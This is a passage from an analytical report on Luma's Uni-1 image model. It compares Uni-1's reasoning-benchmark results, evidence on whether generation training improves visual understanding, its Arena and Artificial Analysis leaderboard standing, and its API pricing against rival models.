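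Part of Luma's March claim holds up. Uni-1 is still ahead of GPT Image 1.5, and it again solved about twice as many logical tasks, 18.0% against 8.0%. But logical tasks, where Uni-1 had looked most impressive, are now one of its weakest categories. Nano Banana Pro and Alibaba's newer Qwen-Image-3.0 each solved 36.0% of them.

Uni-1 does best where it can rely on everyday knowledge. It solved 74.1% of the temporal tasks of this type, such as those involving ageing and wear, and only Nano Banana 2 did better. The ageing pianist on Luma's website is an example of this skill. Uni-1 solved only 42.5% of the causal tasks that depended on details in the particular picture, such as how far a reading on a scale should move.

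Uni-1 scored slightly higher in Chinese than in English, mostly because of the causal tasks, where it scored 67% in Chinese and 57% in English. The editing results in Chinese therefore show no sign of the unreliability that Luma warns developers about in languages other than English.

Uni-1's place in the ranking should be treated with caution, partly because it is unclear which version was tested. Yang and colleagues list the model only as "Luma Uni-1", but they used the companies' official APIs, so they probably tested Uni-1.1 or Uni-1.1 Max. Max might score higher than the standard version.

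Google's image models might have had some advantage because Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded reasoning and consistency, and a smaller Gemini model graded plausibility. But Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human graders on reasoning better than five other candidate judges did. Its average error was 0.48, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4.1, the judge in the original RISEBench. The October scores are therefore probably more trustworthy than the earlier ones, even with some possible bias towards Google.

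### One model with and without reasoning

Rankings can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Uni-1 and Nano Banana Pro also differ in size, training data and much else. A better test is to run the same model with and without writing a plan before it makes the picture. Researchers have done this with several open unified models. WISE, in the last column, tests whether pictures made from text reflect knowledge of culture, time, space and science, with a top score of 1.

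| Model | RISEBench, without → with reasoning | RISEBench++ (English), without → with | WISE, without → with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SenseNova-U1-A3B | 25.3% → 30.0% | – | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| SenseNova-U1-8B | 23.9% → 26.9% | – | 0.69 → 0.78 |
| Bagel | 6.1% → 11.9% | 4.5% → 11.4% | 0.49 → 0.70 |
| InternVL-U | 3.6% → 9.4% | 2.6% → 7.5% (single-image tasks) | 0.46 → 0.58 |

All the results in the table improve with reasoning. Some of the gains on RISEBench are small enough that they could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an improvement in every result. The gains on WISE are larger, particularly for Bagel. This makes sense, since a request may name a chemical reaction without describing its result, and a model that first writes down the result has a much clearer description to work from.

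The gains are less consistent when broken down by category. Of the 17 extra tasks that SenseNova-U1-A3B solved with reasoning, 11 were logical, which raised its logical score from 7.1% to 20.0%. *SenseNova-U1* takes this as a sign that planning helps most on tasks that need explicit reasoning, such as causal and logical ones. But of the 11 extra tasks the 8B version solved, eight were temporal and three were logical, and its causal score did not change. With 85 to 100 tasks per category, these differences may be mostly noise.

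Reasoning is also not enough to make a weak image model good. Even with it, Bagel solved only 11.4% of RISEBench++, and its logical score rose only from 1.0% to 1.5%. InternVL-U gained almost nothing from reasoning in Chinese. For another open model, Step1X-Edit, reasoning raised the score on single-image tasks from about 10% to 14.1%, but adding a step of reflection on the result lowered it to 13.1%.

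Uni-1 may gain more or less than these models do. It starts from a much higher level, and it is autoregressive, while SenseNova-U1 generates images with a method related to diffusion. This kind of comparison can also overstate the benefit, because training a model to plan first may make it worse at drawing without a plan.

Luma could settle the question for Uni-1 by running RISEBench with the reasoning disabled. Outsiders can't easily run this test, because the API has no setting that turns the reasoning off.

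### Reasoning in a separate model

Luma's objection to chained models is that they lose information in the handoff. Yang and colleagues built such a chain and measured what each part added. Their RISE-Agent links existing models without any further training:

1. A planner, GPT-5.1, looks at the picture and the instruction and works out what the result should be. It can search the web and use seven small programs for jobs such as arithmetic, finding the shortest path and solving Sudoku. It then writes a new prompt or a list of exact drawing operations.
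2. An executor carries out the plan. For most edits this is FLUX.2 Klein 9B, a small open image model from Black Forest Labs. For diagrams and puzzles it can use ordinary code to draw a line, move a piece or recolour a cell, which leaves every other pixel untouched.
3. A verifier, Gemini 3 Flash, inspects the result and accepts it, requests a correction or sends the task back to the planner. The system allows one new plan and two corrections per task.

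The table shows the percentage of English tasks solved at each stage, with Uni-1 for comparison.

| System | Temporal | Causal | Spatial | Logical | Counterfactual | Hybrid | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B alone | 16.0 | 16.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| With planner | 58.0 | 50.5 | 48.0 | 14.0 | 51.0 | 13.0 | 40.5 |
| With planner and tools | 50.5 | 56.0 | 37.5 | 32.0 | 61.0 | 12.0 | 42.6 |
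| With planner, tools and verifier | 58.5 | 58.0 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 48.0 |
| Uni-1 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 50.5 | 18.0 | 55.0 | 24.0 | 45.2 |

The second row matters most for Luma's argument because it describes a chained system of the kind Luma criticizes. The planner more than tripled the image model's score, a gain of almost 28 points, while the open models in the previous comparison gained three to seven points on the two editing tests by reasoning internally.

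The larger gain may come from GPT-5.1 being a far stronger reasoner than Bagel or InternVL-U, so it doesn't show that reasoning works better outside the image model. The chain in this experiment also loses less information than Luma assumes in its argument. FLUX.2 receives the original picture along with the new prompt, so the planner only has to describe the change, not the whole scene.

The comparison with Uni-1 is close. Uni-1 beat the planner-only system by almost five points. That difference is probably real, but it is small given that the chain's image model alone solved only 12.9% of the tasks. The complete agent scored almost three points higher than Uni-1 in English, which could be chance, and eight points lower in Chinese. The agent's clearest advantage is on logical tasks, where it solved 39% and Uni-1 solved 18%.

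Some of that advantage comes from tools that suit the test. The same researchers designed both the agent and the benchmark, and the agent has a Sudoku solver while the benchmark includes Sudoku puzzles. Adding the tools also lowered the spatial score from 48.0% to 37.5%, probably because lines and patches drawn by code look wrong in a photograph.

The verifier's contribution is harder to interpret because Gemini 3 Flash also produced two of the three grades. An agent that revises a picture until it passes Gemini's check has an advantage when Gemini grades the final result. This doesn't affect the planner's gain, which came before the verifier was in use.

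Four other agents scored much lower on the single-image tasks, from 3.5% to 21.8%. A chain can evidently make pictures poorly, as Luma says, but not all chains do.

In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) found a similar effect in pictures made from text alone. Their test has 801 prompts with requirements that are hard to meet but easy to check, such as a compass on a boat whose needle points at the setting sun. The strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every such requirement. Software marks the relevant objects in each picture and a program counts or measures them, so the grade depends less on a language model's general impression. The researchers did not test Uni-1.

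OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 had a strict score of 14.9, which rose to 33.0 when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first. Nano Banana Pro, the best image model without such help, scored 23.9.

One prompt, for 23 dice that add up to 131, shows why rewriting can make such a difference. A rewriter could change it to sixteen dice showing six and seven showing five. The image model still has to draw exactly 23 dice, but it no longer has to do any arithmetic. On prompts that involve a hidden calculation like this one, the strict score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. On prompts about accurate lettering, it rose from 30.4 to 62.2.

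The results depended heavily on the quality of the rewriter. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built to improve image prompts, raised the overall score only from 14.9 to 15.1. Hu and colleagues also had language models write code that draws the picture in a web browser, without an image model. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5 this way, higher than any of the image models, though its pictures were less attractive. The main obstacle for prompts like these seems to be working out what to draw.

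Spatial prompts were the exception, and they give Luma's argument its best support. GPT-5.6 Sol's rewriting did not improve GPT-Image-2.5's results on spatial and 3D prompts. The strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, while a more lenient score that gives partial credit stayed at about 34. The fall may be chance, since there are only about 90 prompts of each type. But it is plausible that words convey exact geometry poorly, and that a model which reasons and draws in one sequence would have an advantage there. RISE-Agent's planner more than doubled FLUX.2's spatial score, but FLUX.2 is a much weaker image model and also had the original picture to work from.

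## Does learning to make images improve a model's understanding of them?

Learning to make images helps some models with geometry and spatial layout. It usually changes little on ordinary questions about pictures, and in some designs it makes the answers worse. Luma's evidence is a single comparison, in which Uni-1 scored 2.3 points higher on an object-detection test than a version not trained to generate images. A gap of that size is believable, but Luma has disclosed too little about the two versions to show that generation training caused it.

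### Why drawing might help

Luma AI claims on its technical page that learning to generate images "materially improves fine-grained visual understanding", by which it means reasoning about regions, objects and layouts.

Learning to make images could plausibly improve a model's understanding of them, because drawing a scene requires details that a caption can leave out. "A dog on a sofa" is a correct caption whether the dog lies on the left or the right, so a model trained only to describe pictures can ignore the dog's position and where its paws end and the cushion begins. To draw the same scene, it has to place every part. If one network does both jobs, what it learns about edges and positions from drawing could also help it interpret photographs.

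Learning to make images might instead do little for understanding, or even harm it. To draw the sofa well, the model has to get the weave of the fabric right, which hardly helps it recognize a sofa. *UniHetero* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes a mismatch between the high-level features that understanding needs and the low-level textures that generation needs. Both tasks also adjust the same weights during training, and they can require conflicting changes. *Generation as Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) attributes frequent losses in understanding to this conflict.

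### How ODinW-13 scores a detection

Luma tested its claim on ODinW-13 (Object Detection in the Wild). The model receives a picture and a list of category names, and has to return the coordinates of a box around every object in those categories. The benchmark uses 13 image collections from a larger set of 35. The 13 range from everyday photographs to thermal images, aquarium pictures and aerial views from maritime drones, according to *Task-Agnostic Incremental Vision-Language Object Detection via Prompt Augmentation and Distribution-Aware Fusion* (2026). *Visual Textualization for Image Prompted Object Detection* (2025) cautions that the categories may already appear in a model's training data.

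Suppose a fish fills a square of 100 × 100 pixels, and the model returns a box of the same size that sits 20 pixels too far right and 10 pixels too low. The two boxes share 80 × 90 = 7,200 pixels and together cover 20,000 − 7,200 = 12,800. The ratio of these areas is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = 7,200 / 12,800 ≈ 0.56

The box counts as a hit if its IoU reaches a set threshold. The convention is to repeat the scoring at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and average the results. This box would count at 0.50 and 0.55 and fail at the other eight, although most people would say the model had found the fish.

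Exact placement matters a great deal. *WeDetect* (2025) reports that a dedicated detector, WeDetect-Base, scores 69.4 at a threshold of 0.50 and 57.0 at 0.75 on a standard collection of everyday photographs. Its average score is 52.1.

The score also depends on how many objects the model misses and how many boxes it gets wrong. If an aquarium photograph contains four fish and the model returns five boxes, three of them hits, its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4. A dedicated detector attaches a confidence to each box, so the evaluator can start with the surest box, add the others one at a time and plot precision against recall. Average precision is the area under that curve:

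AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all categories, and the ODinW-13 score is the average mAP of the 13 collections.

Models that write their boxes as text don't usually rank them. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), one of two sources Luma cites for its test procedure, sets every confidence to 1.0. Without a ranking, the curve has roughly one level, and AP is about precision times recall, or 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 for the aquarium photograph. A score of 46 is much better than it sounds, because a model can get it while finding most of the objects.

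### Luma's two versions of Uni-1

In Luma's chart, as VentureBeat reported it, Uni-1 scores 46.2 and the version without generation training scores 43.9. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 46.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Thinking scores 43.2. Luma probably took its rivals' scores from the Qwen team's page for the newer Qwen3.5, which lists the same two figures and is Luma's other source for the procedure.

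| Model | ODinW-13 (mAP) |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL, instruct version | 48.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 |
| Uni-1 | 46.2 |
| Uni-1 without generation training | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, thinking version | 43.2 |

VentureBeat correctly wrote that Uni-1 significantly outperformed Qwen3-VL-Thinking, the version of Qwen3-VL that reasons at length before it answers. The report that Luma cites also gives a score for the instruct version, which answers directly and beats Uni-1 by 2.4 points. Uni-1 is a good detector for a model that mainly makes pictures, but models that cannot make pictures do slightly better.

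The two Qwen3-VL versions are the same size and neither generates images, yet their scores are 5.4 points apart. Differences in training unrelated to image generation can evidently change this score by more than twice the 2.3-point gap in Luma's chart.

VentureBeat called the gap "direct evidence" that learning to create images improves understanding. It would be, if Luma had changed nothing else. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this very question, measures the benefit of generation as a difference between two scores:

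Δ = score of the unified model − score of its understanding-only base

Uni-1 scores 46.2 on object detection with generation training and 43.9 without it, a difference (Δ) of 2.3. This would measure the effect of generation training only if both models had the same foundation and were trained with matched data and computing power. Even then, some of the difference could be due to chance variation in a single training run.

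Luma has not disclosed whether the two versions saw the same number of pictures or trained for the same length of time. The full model may have had more of either, which could improve detection even if learning to generate images didn't help. But if both versions had the same total training budget, the full model used part of it on generation and saw fewer understanding examples, so the 2.3-point gain could understate the benefit of learning to generate. Outsiders can't check even the full model's score of 46.2 on ODinW-13, because the benchmark requires coordinates and the API returns only an image file.

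Luma's claim is about fine-grained understanding, and object detection is a reasonable test of that. The heading above the claim on the technical page, "Visual Generation Improves Understanding", is broader. A model can place boxes accurately and still misread a chart or fail a geometry problem, and Luma has published no chart or geometry results for the two versions.

### Experiments with and without generation training

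Research groups have run more controlled comparisons. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, Han, Tong and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit to understanding from learning to generate images. They started from a small language model and trained every version on the same 50 billion tokens of image-understanding data, plus between zero and 200 billion tokens of image-generation data. All versions then went through the same final training on visual questions.

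The researchers tested the versions on 16 benchmarks covering general perception, knowledge, text and charts, and visual skills such as counting and judging depth. Scores varied slightly, with no trend. The version with the most generation data had trained on five times as many total tokens as the version with none, so it had ample opportunity to benefit from the extra images. More understanding data, however, made the generated images markedly better.

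In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) found that learning to make images could improve or harm a model's understanding, depending on how the network was built. They work at Nanyang Technological University and at SenseTime, which has its own unified model, SenseNova-U1. They trained every version of their model on about 78 million understanding examples, and trained the joint versions on about 185 million additional examples of making or editing images.

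One design processed everything in a single network. The other kept text in a pretrained language model and handled all the visual tokens in a new branch with no prior training.

| Type of question | One shared network, without → with generation | Separate visual branch, without → with generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | 67.8 → 68.7 | 64.2 → 61.6 |
| Text, charts and diagrams | 72.0 → 72.1 | 66.8 → 62.1 |
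| Fine visual detail and spatial layout | 60.7 → 61.8 | 59.5 → 57.5 |

The shared network improved most on visual detail and layout, where Luma also claims a benefit, but only by about one point, and it became worse at making images. With the separate branch, the images improved but understanding fell, by almost five points on text and charts. Wu and colleagues think that whichever job dominates the shared computation gains from the other, while the other gets worse.

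They avoided this trade-off with a third design, which kept understanding in the language model and used a separate branch only for drawing. It scored 69.0, 72.1 and 62.4 on the three types of question and also made good images, although its training also included repairing partly hidden pictures.

Luma's description of Uni-1 is closest to the shared network. But Wu and colleagues generated images with a method related to diffusion, and they have not tested whether their results hold for fully autoregressive models.

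*LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a model closer to Uni-1 in that it predicts text and discrete image tokens one after another. Its developers trained one version on 100 billion understanding tokens and another on 50 billion understanding tokens and 50 billion generation tokens. After they adjusted for the smaller amount of understanding data, the two versions' prediction errors on understanding differed by a negligible 0.006, so learning to generate images neither harmed nor visibly improved understanding in this test.

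### Why the studies disagree

The answer probably depends partly on the type of task. Han and colleagues examined this with computer-rendered scenes of simple shapes, from which they could remove one concept at a time. In one experiment they removed a colour, such as yellow, from all the understanding data but left it in the drawing data. The model then answered questions about yellow objects no better than a model that had never encountered the colour.

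However, when the researchers put the missing concept back for a short further round of training, the model that had practised drawing it learned to recognize it much faster. Across the colours and shapes they tested, its average accuracy during this round was 13 to 27 percentage points higher.

Han and colleagues infer that learning to draw gives a model detailed visual knowledge, which it can use only after learning to connect it with words. Most standard benchmarks need little of this detail, while tasks that involve boundaries, depth and perspective need a lot. By this reasoning, object detection is one of the tasks more likely to benefit, which supports Luma's case. But the explanation is incomplete, because their own tests of counting and depth showed no trend. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues ran ODinW-13.

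The results for 3D space fit this account better. Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict, among other things, how a room looks after the camera moves. Its average score on nine tests of spatial understanding rose from 57.2 to 59.0, and eight of the scores improved. That gain is close to Luma's.

The effect also depends on what the model has to produce. Chen and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, trained four versions of a model on three passes through the same 80 million image-text pairs, changing mainly the training objective. The version that learned only to produce text scored 63.6% on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding. When the model also had to predict features from another vision network, which compactly describe the picture's content, the score rose to 64.6%. When it had to help reproduce the pixels as well, the score fell to 61.7%. Starting with a larger,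 pretrained image decoder recovered about one point of that drop.

*Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small unified model, Harmon-1.5B. Learning to generate ordinary pixels did not improve its understanding. Learning to generate depth maps, which show distance, raised its score on a test of spatial relations from 59.0 to 60.4. Segmentation maps, which mark the area each object covers, then raised its score on a test for visual errors from 48.3 to 49.3. These gains are small, but they support the original argument quite directly. Understanding seems to benefit from learning to generate outlines and distances, so a model that learns mostly texture may improve little. This makes Uni-1's undisclosed image tokens important, because they determine how much texture the main network has to predict.

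The amount of data could explain some of the more optimistic results. *UnifiedVisual* (2025) kept the understanding data at 120,000 examples while adding increasing amounts of generation data. The model steadily improved on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. *Cheers* (2026), with about 850,000 examples of each kind, found that joint training matched or slightly beat training on understanding alone. Chen and colleagues argue that in small experiments the extra data may matter more than the task of generating images, and that the effect on understanding was mostly negative in earlier work with more than 100 million examples.

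Wu and colleagues used geometry problems to test the role of the extra data directly. They trained one version of a model on understanding data alone. A second version also learned to draw and edit geometric diagrams, and a third received the same additional diagrams but learned to describe them in words.

| Additional training | Geometry3K | PGPS9K | MathVerse | MathVista |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
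| None | 59.9 | 72.4 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
| Describing the diagrams | 63.6 | 73.9 | 59.1 | 73.6 |
| Drawing the diagrams | 65.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 74.3 |

Drawing helped on all four tests, and on three of them it helped more than describing did. This is the best evidence so far that drawing itself can teach a model something about pictures. But on Geometry3K, describing the diagrams alone produced two-thirds of the 5.5-point gain. Without the describing-only version for comparison, the whole gain would have looked like the effect of drawing. Luma has published no such comparison for Uni-1.

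## How does Uni-1 compare with rival models in quality and price?

Uni-1 is a good image model at a moderate price, but no independent vote supports Luma's claim that people prefer it to all its rivals. The updated version, Uni-1.1, entered the main public ranking in May 2026 at about seventh or eighth place. By November it was around 26th in two of the three main lists, mostly because newer models had overtaken it. The standard version costs about four cents a picture, less than half what Google charges at the same resolution. Several other companies charge less than Luma for pictures that voters like at least as much.

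### How votes become a rating

Most rankings of image models come from blind votes. On the website of Arena (2026), which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor picks the better result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that counting wins would not be enough, because a model could win often just by meeting weak opponents. Arena therefore calculates ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. People usually call these Elo ratings, after the chess rating system.

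The gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Here the gap is the opponent's rating minus the model's own. The model should win half the votes against an equally rated opponent, about 36% against one rated 100 points higher, and about 24% against one rated 200 points higher.

Score differences are meaningful only within one list. The testing company Artificial Analysis, for example, fixes the model FLUX.2 [dev] at 1000 and rates the others relative to it, so a 1039 there is not necessarily worse than a 1188 on Arena.

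### Luma's first place in March

Luma AI says on its product page that Uni-1 ranks first in "human preference Elo" overall, in style and editing, and in reference-based generation, and second in text-to-image. According to The Decoder, Google's Nano Banana ranked ahead of it in text-to-image. The page does not explain who voted, how many votes there were, which requests the voters saw or which rival models were compared. VentureBeat attributed the rankings to Luma and noted that rigorous independent testing was still at an early stage.

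The votes probably did not come from Arena's public lists. On 26 March, four days after Uni-1 opened to the public, Arena ranked 39 models for editing, and none was Luma's. On 9 April, its list for photorealistic pictures included one Luma model, ranked 44th of 54. That model already had 56,000 votes and a rating close to Photon's on later lists, so it was almost certainly Photon, an older Luma model. Luma may have run its own comparison or paid for one. Such a test can be fair, but the company that runs it chooses the requests, and Luma has not published them.

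Later votes make the claim hard to believe. On 12 May, the five OpenAI and Google models that had led Arena's editing list in March were still ahead of both Luma entries, with ratings between 1373 and 1393, compared with 1336 for Luma's better entry. Uni-1 had supposedly beaten these models in March, and by May Luma was competing with an updated version. Luma still repeated the claim, in the present tense, in its May post on the API.

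The Decoder's hands-on test was more favourable, though it covered only one request. The Decoder asked for a monkey with a pink banana, sitting on a tiger, with the site's usual horse riding an astronaut behind them. Uni-1 got this right in all three attempts. The Decoder judged the result as good as Nano Banana Pro's, "possibly even better", and clearly better than the one from Midjourney v8, which struggled with the same request.

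The prompt helped the model a lot by describing the astronaut as a "living 'spacesuit horse saddle'" and stating twice that the horse was the rider. The test therefore shows that Uni-1 can follow a detailed instruction that goes against familiar patterns, but it doesn't show whether the model can work out an unusual scene from a brief one. The Luma agent that handled the request may also have contributed to the result.

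### What "top 3 lab" meant

In its 5 May post on its API, Luma AI described itself as a "top 3 lab in the Image Arena" for both text-to-image and editing. This ranking counts only each company's best model, so Luma could be third even if OpenAI and Google had a dozen models ahead of it.

A week later, on 12 May, Luma ranked fourth among companies in editing, with seven models from OpenAI, Google and xAI ahead of its best entry. Luma may still have been right when it made the claim. xAI's best model had fewer than 9,000 votes by 12 May and had not been on the March list, so it could have been added after Luma's post. Without that model, Luma would have led xAI by seven points, which is within the margin of error. But The Decoder's article on the same launch, *Luma opens Uni-1.1 image model API*, already put Uni-1.1 at "7-8 in both categories", behind OpenAI, Google and xAI's Grok Imagine.

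By 5 June, Luma ranked seventh among companies on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard, with Reve, Microsoft and Ideogram also ahead of it. The top entries from Reve and Ideogram each had fewer than 5,000 votes and were probably new.

The company ranking was easy to mistake for a ranking of individual models. Machine Heart's *Luma's Uni‑1.1 API Launch* reported that Uni-1.1 and Uni-1.1 Max placed in the top three of the leaderboard, but neither model ranked that high on any of the dated lists.

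### The record from May to November

The table shows how Luma's two newest models scored on the main leaderboards. The last column applies the Elo formula to the gap between the better Luma model and the leader.

| Date (2026) | List | Places (ratings) | Leader's rating | Expected win rate against the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | Arena, single-image editing | 8th and 12th of 48 (1336, 1306) | 1467 | 32% |
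| 22 May | Arena, single-image editing | 9th and 11th of 47 (1339, 1315) | 1467 | 32% |
| 5 June | Arena, text-to-image | 10th and 12th of 70 (1191, 1175) | 1385 | 25% |
| September | Artificial Analysis, editing | 20th and 28th of 79 (1068, 1039) | 1181 | 34% |
| September | Artificial Analysis, text-to-image | 33rd and 49th of 165 (1014, 993) | 1195 | 26% |
| Mid-November | Arena, text-to-image | 26th and 28th of 86 (1188, 1181) | 1428 | 20% |
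| 16 November | Arena, single-image editing | Uni-1.1 Max 26th of 64 | 1519 | 32% at most |
| 16 November | Arena, multi-image editing | Uni-1.1 Max 18th of 48 | 1527 | 26% at most |

Arena's lists up to June, and its text-to-image list from mid-November, mostly name the company behind each entry but not the model. The two higher Luma entries are almost certainly Uni-1.1 and Uni-1.1 Max, because Machine Heart names both as Arena entries and Arena's other November pages name Uni-1.1 Max. It is less clear which of the two has the higher Arena rating, but Max is rated higher on Artificial Analysis' lists. For the last two rows, Arena published ratings for only the top fifteen models, so the win rates are upper limits based on the fifteenth model's rating.

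Luma's models fell behind because they did not improve while rivals did. Between June and November, the text-to-image rating of the better one went from 1191 to 1188, a change well within the margin of error, but its rank dropped from 10th to 26th. OpenAI raised the top rating by 43 points in the same period. The expected share of voters preferring the Luma model's picture to the leader's fell from 25% to 20% by mid-November.

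Other companies' models also fell quickly in the rankings. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 ranked second for editing at its June release, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*, and was 12th by 16 November, but Microsoft had replaced it by then. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (August 2026) reports a 79-point gain in text-to-image over MAI-Image-2.5, enough for the new model to win about 61% of votes against the old one. Microsoft had released version 2.7 by November, while Luma was still on Uni-1.1.

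Uni-1.1 Max has its best rank in multi-image editing, where a request includes several pictures. This task is similar to the reference-based work for which Luma claimed first place in March. Even there, Uni-1.1 Max ranked below Nano Banana 2, which was 10th, and two versions of Nano Banana Pro, which were 12th and 13th. Both models came out before Uni-1.

Uni-1.1 Max's ranking seems to vary little with the type of picture. It was 27th of 88 on Arena's art list of 29 November and 29th of 87 on its 3D modelling list of 21 November.

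Uni-1.1 is much better than Luma's previous image model, Photon, which was 73rd on the art list. The entry that matches Photon in the mid-November text-to-image list has a rating of 1036, so voters would choose the better Uni-1.1 version over it about 71% of the time.

Artificial Analysis uses different voters and gets a similar result. According to its *Image Editing Leaderboard*, the ratings combine votes from a panel of paid participants recruited through Prolific with public votes cast before 2026. Both Luma models on the list date from May, so all their votes must have come from the paid panel. Artificial Analysis calls them Luma UNI 1 and UNI 1 Max, but their prices and release month match Uni-1.1 and Uni-1.1 Max.

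In editing, the panel preferred Nano Banana 2 (1108), GPT Image 1.5 (1102) and Nano Banana Pro (1099) to Uni-1.1 Max (1068). The gaps are modest, and Max would win about 44% of votes against Nano Banana 2. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, it would win only about 35% against the same model. Midjourney v7 Alpha ranks much lower there, in 112th place. This fits The Decoder's impression that Uni-1 is ahead of Midjourney, although The Decoder tested the newer v8.

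These votes and the reasoning tests measure somewhat different things. Uni-1 solved more reasoning edits than GPT Image 1.5 in October, yet voters prefer GPT Image 1.5. Most requests to an image model don't require this kind of reasoning, so a model can be better at it and still lose most votes.

### Can the votes be trusted?

Singh and colleagues examined two million votes on Arena's text models from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Google's and OpenAI's models also appeared in far more comparisons than most others, which gave the two companies more data about what voters ask and like. Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%.

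When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with Arena-style requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company can therefore improve its model's rating by training it to suit Arena's voters, without making it better in general.

They also found that Arena had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models. This can distort the ratings, because the calculation needs enough comparisons to link old and new models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study because their own model appeared infrequently.

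*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats the criticism and also argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive an output is to typical users with typical requests, rather than how well a model does in long, consequential work. The argument is about chatbots, but it applies to images in at least one respect. A voter can see which of two perfume advertisements looks better, but probably won't check whether the bottle matches the real product, as the advertiser needs it to.

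It is unclear how much of this affects Luma's position, because Singh and colleagues studied text models and their findings may not apply to image models. Arena's vote counts provide a rough check on one of the problems, unequal exposure. Between 12 and 22 May, Luma's two models gained about 10,000 and 10,600 votes in single-image editing, while three OpenAI models gained about 12,000 each and two Google models about 13,500 each. Luma's models appeared slightly less often but still received many votes.

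Private testing could matter more, but luck alone would not explain the gaps. If a company tested ten equally good versions, each with a rating margin of 12 points either way (Arena's margin for a model with about 3,000 votes), the highest-rated version would look about nine points better than it is. Luma's best model was 240 points behind the leader in mid-November. Companies could gain more by choosing among versions that differ in quality or by training on voters' preferences, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much more. Still, Arena's public voters and Artificial Analysis' paid panel agree, which makes it unlikely that Uni-1.1 is actually the best model.

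### The launch price

At launch, Luma charged $45.45 per million tokens of image output. At 2,000 tokens per image, a picture made from text cost:

2,000 × $45.45 / 1,000,000 = $0.0909

Each reference image also counted as 2,000 tokens, but at the much lower input price of $1.20 per million, so it added $0.0024. Reasoning text cost $3.00 per million tokens, so even a long plan of 1,000 tokens would have added only $0.003. Luma's per-image prices seem to leave out the cost of reasoning text.

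The Decoder compared these prices with Google's at the same 2,048-pixel resolution. For a picture made from text, Uni-1 was 10% cheaper than Nano Banana 2 ($0.101) and 32% cheaper than Nano Banana Pro ($0.134). VentureBeat's "10 to 30 percent lower cost" is about right for this case.

Adding reference images reduced Uni-1's price advantage. With four, it cost $0.1005, about the same as Nano Banana 2. With eight, it cost $0.1101, 9% more than Nano Banana 2. This matters because Luma promotes the use of many references as one of Uni-1's strengths.

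The Decoder's comparison is slightly unfair to Luma because it lists the same Google price however many reference images a request includes, although Google charges for them. In *Pricing of nano banana?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user quotes a charge of $0.0011 per input image for Nano Banana Pro. Nano Banana 2 probably costs less for input. According to *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview*, a post on the same forum, Google's own pages listed its input price as both $0.25 and $0.50 per million tokens. Even at Pro's input charge, eight reference images would raise Nano Banana 2's price to only about $0.11, level with Uni-1.

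Nano Banana 2 was also cheaper for small sizes, at about $0.067 for a 1,024-pixel image and $0.045 for a 512-pixel one. Luma has no lower price for small sizes because Uni-1 always produces images at 2,048 pixels.

Prices per million tokens are a poor guide to what a picture costs. Uni-1 was 62% cheaper than Google's Nano Banana Pro per output token but only 32% cheaper per 2,048-pixel image, because Google's model used fewer tokens. Google charged $120 per million output tokens, and an image of that size took 1,120 tokens.

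### Less than half the price?

Luma cut its price per image for Uni-1 by more than half in May. According to Luma AI's *Pricing*, an image generated from text then cost $0.0404 with Uni-1.1 and $0.10 with Uni-1.1 Max, and each reference image added $0.003. Max cost more than Uni-1 had in March. On the day of the change, Roebuck's Luma page *How much does the Uni-1 API cost to use?* still listed about $0.09 per image, and Luma's main product page still does.

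The new prices have lasted. Luma AI's *Build with Luma APIs* listed the same dollar amounts in October. By late November, Luma had switched to pricing in credits, charging 14 credits for a Uni-1.1 image and 34 for a Max image. At the May rate of roughly $0.003 per credit, that comes to about $0.042 and $0.102.

In its May post, Luma promised "less than half the price and latency of comparable models" without naming the models. Luma has published no timings for rivals to support the latency claim. The price claim is easier to test because Artificial Analysis lists each company's price for 1,000 images at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels with default settings.

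| Model | Editing rating | Text-to-image rating | Price per 1,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max) | 1181 | 1195 | $210.70 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 1135 | 1148 | $38.90 |
| GPT Image 2 (high) | 1122 | 1171 | $211.00 |
| Muse Image (Meta) | 1117 | 1112 | $10.00 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1108 | 1124 | $67.00 |
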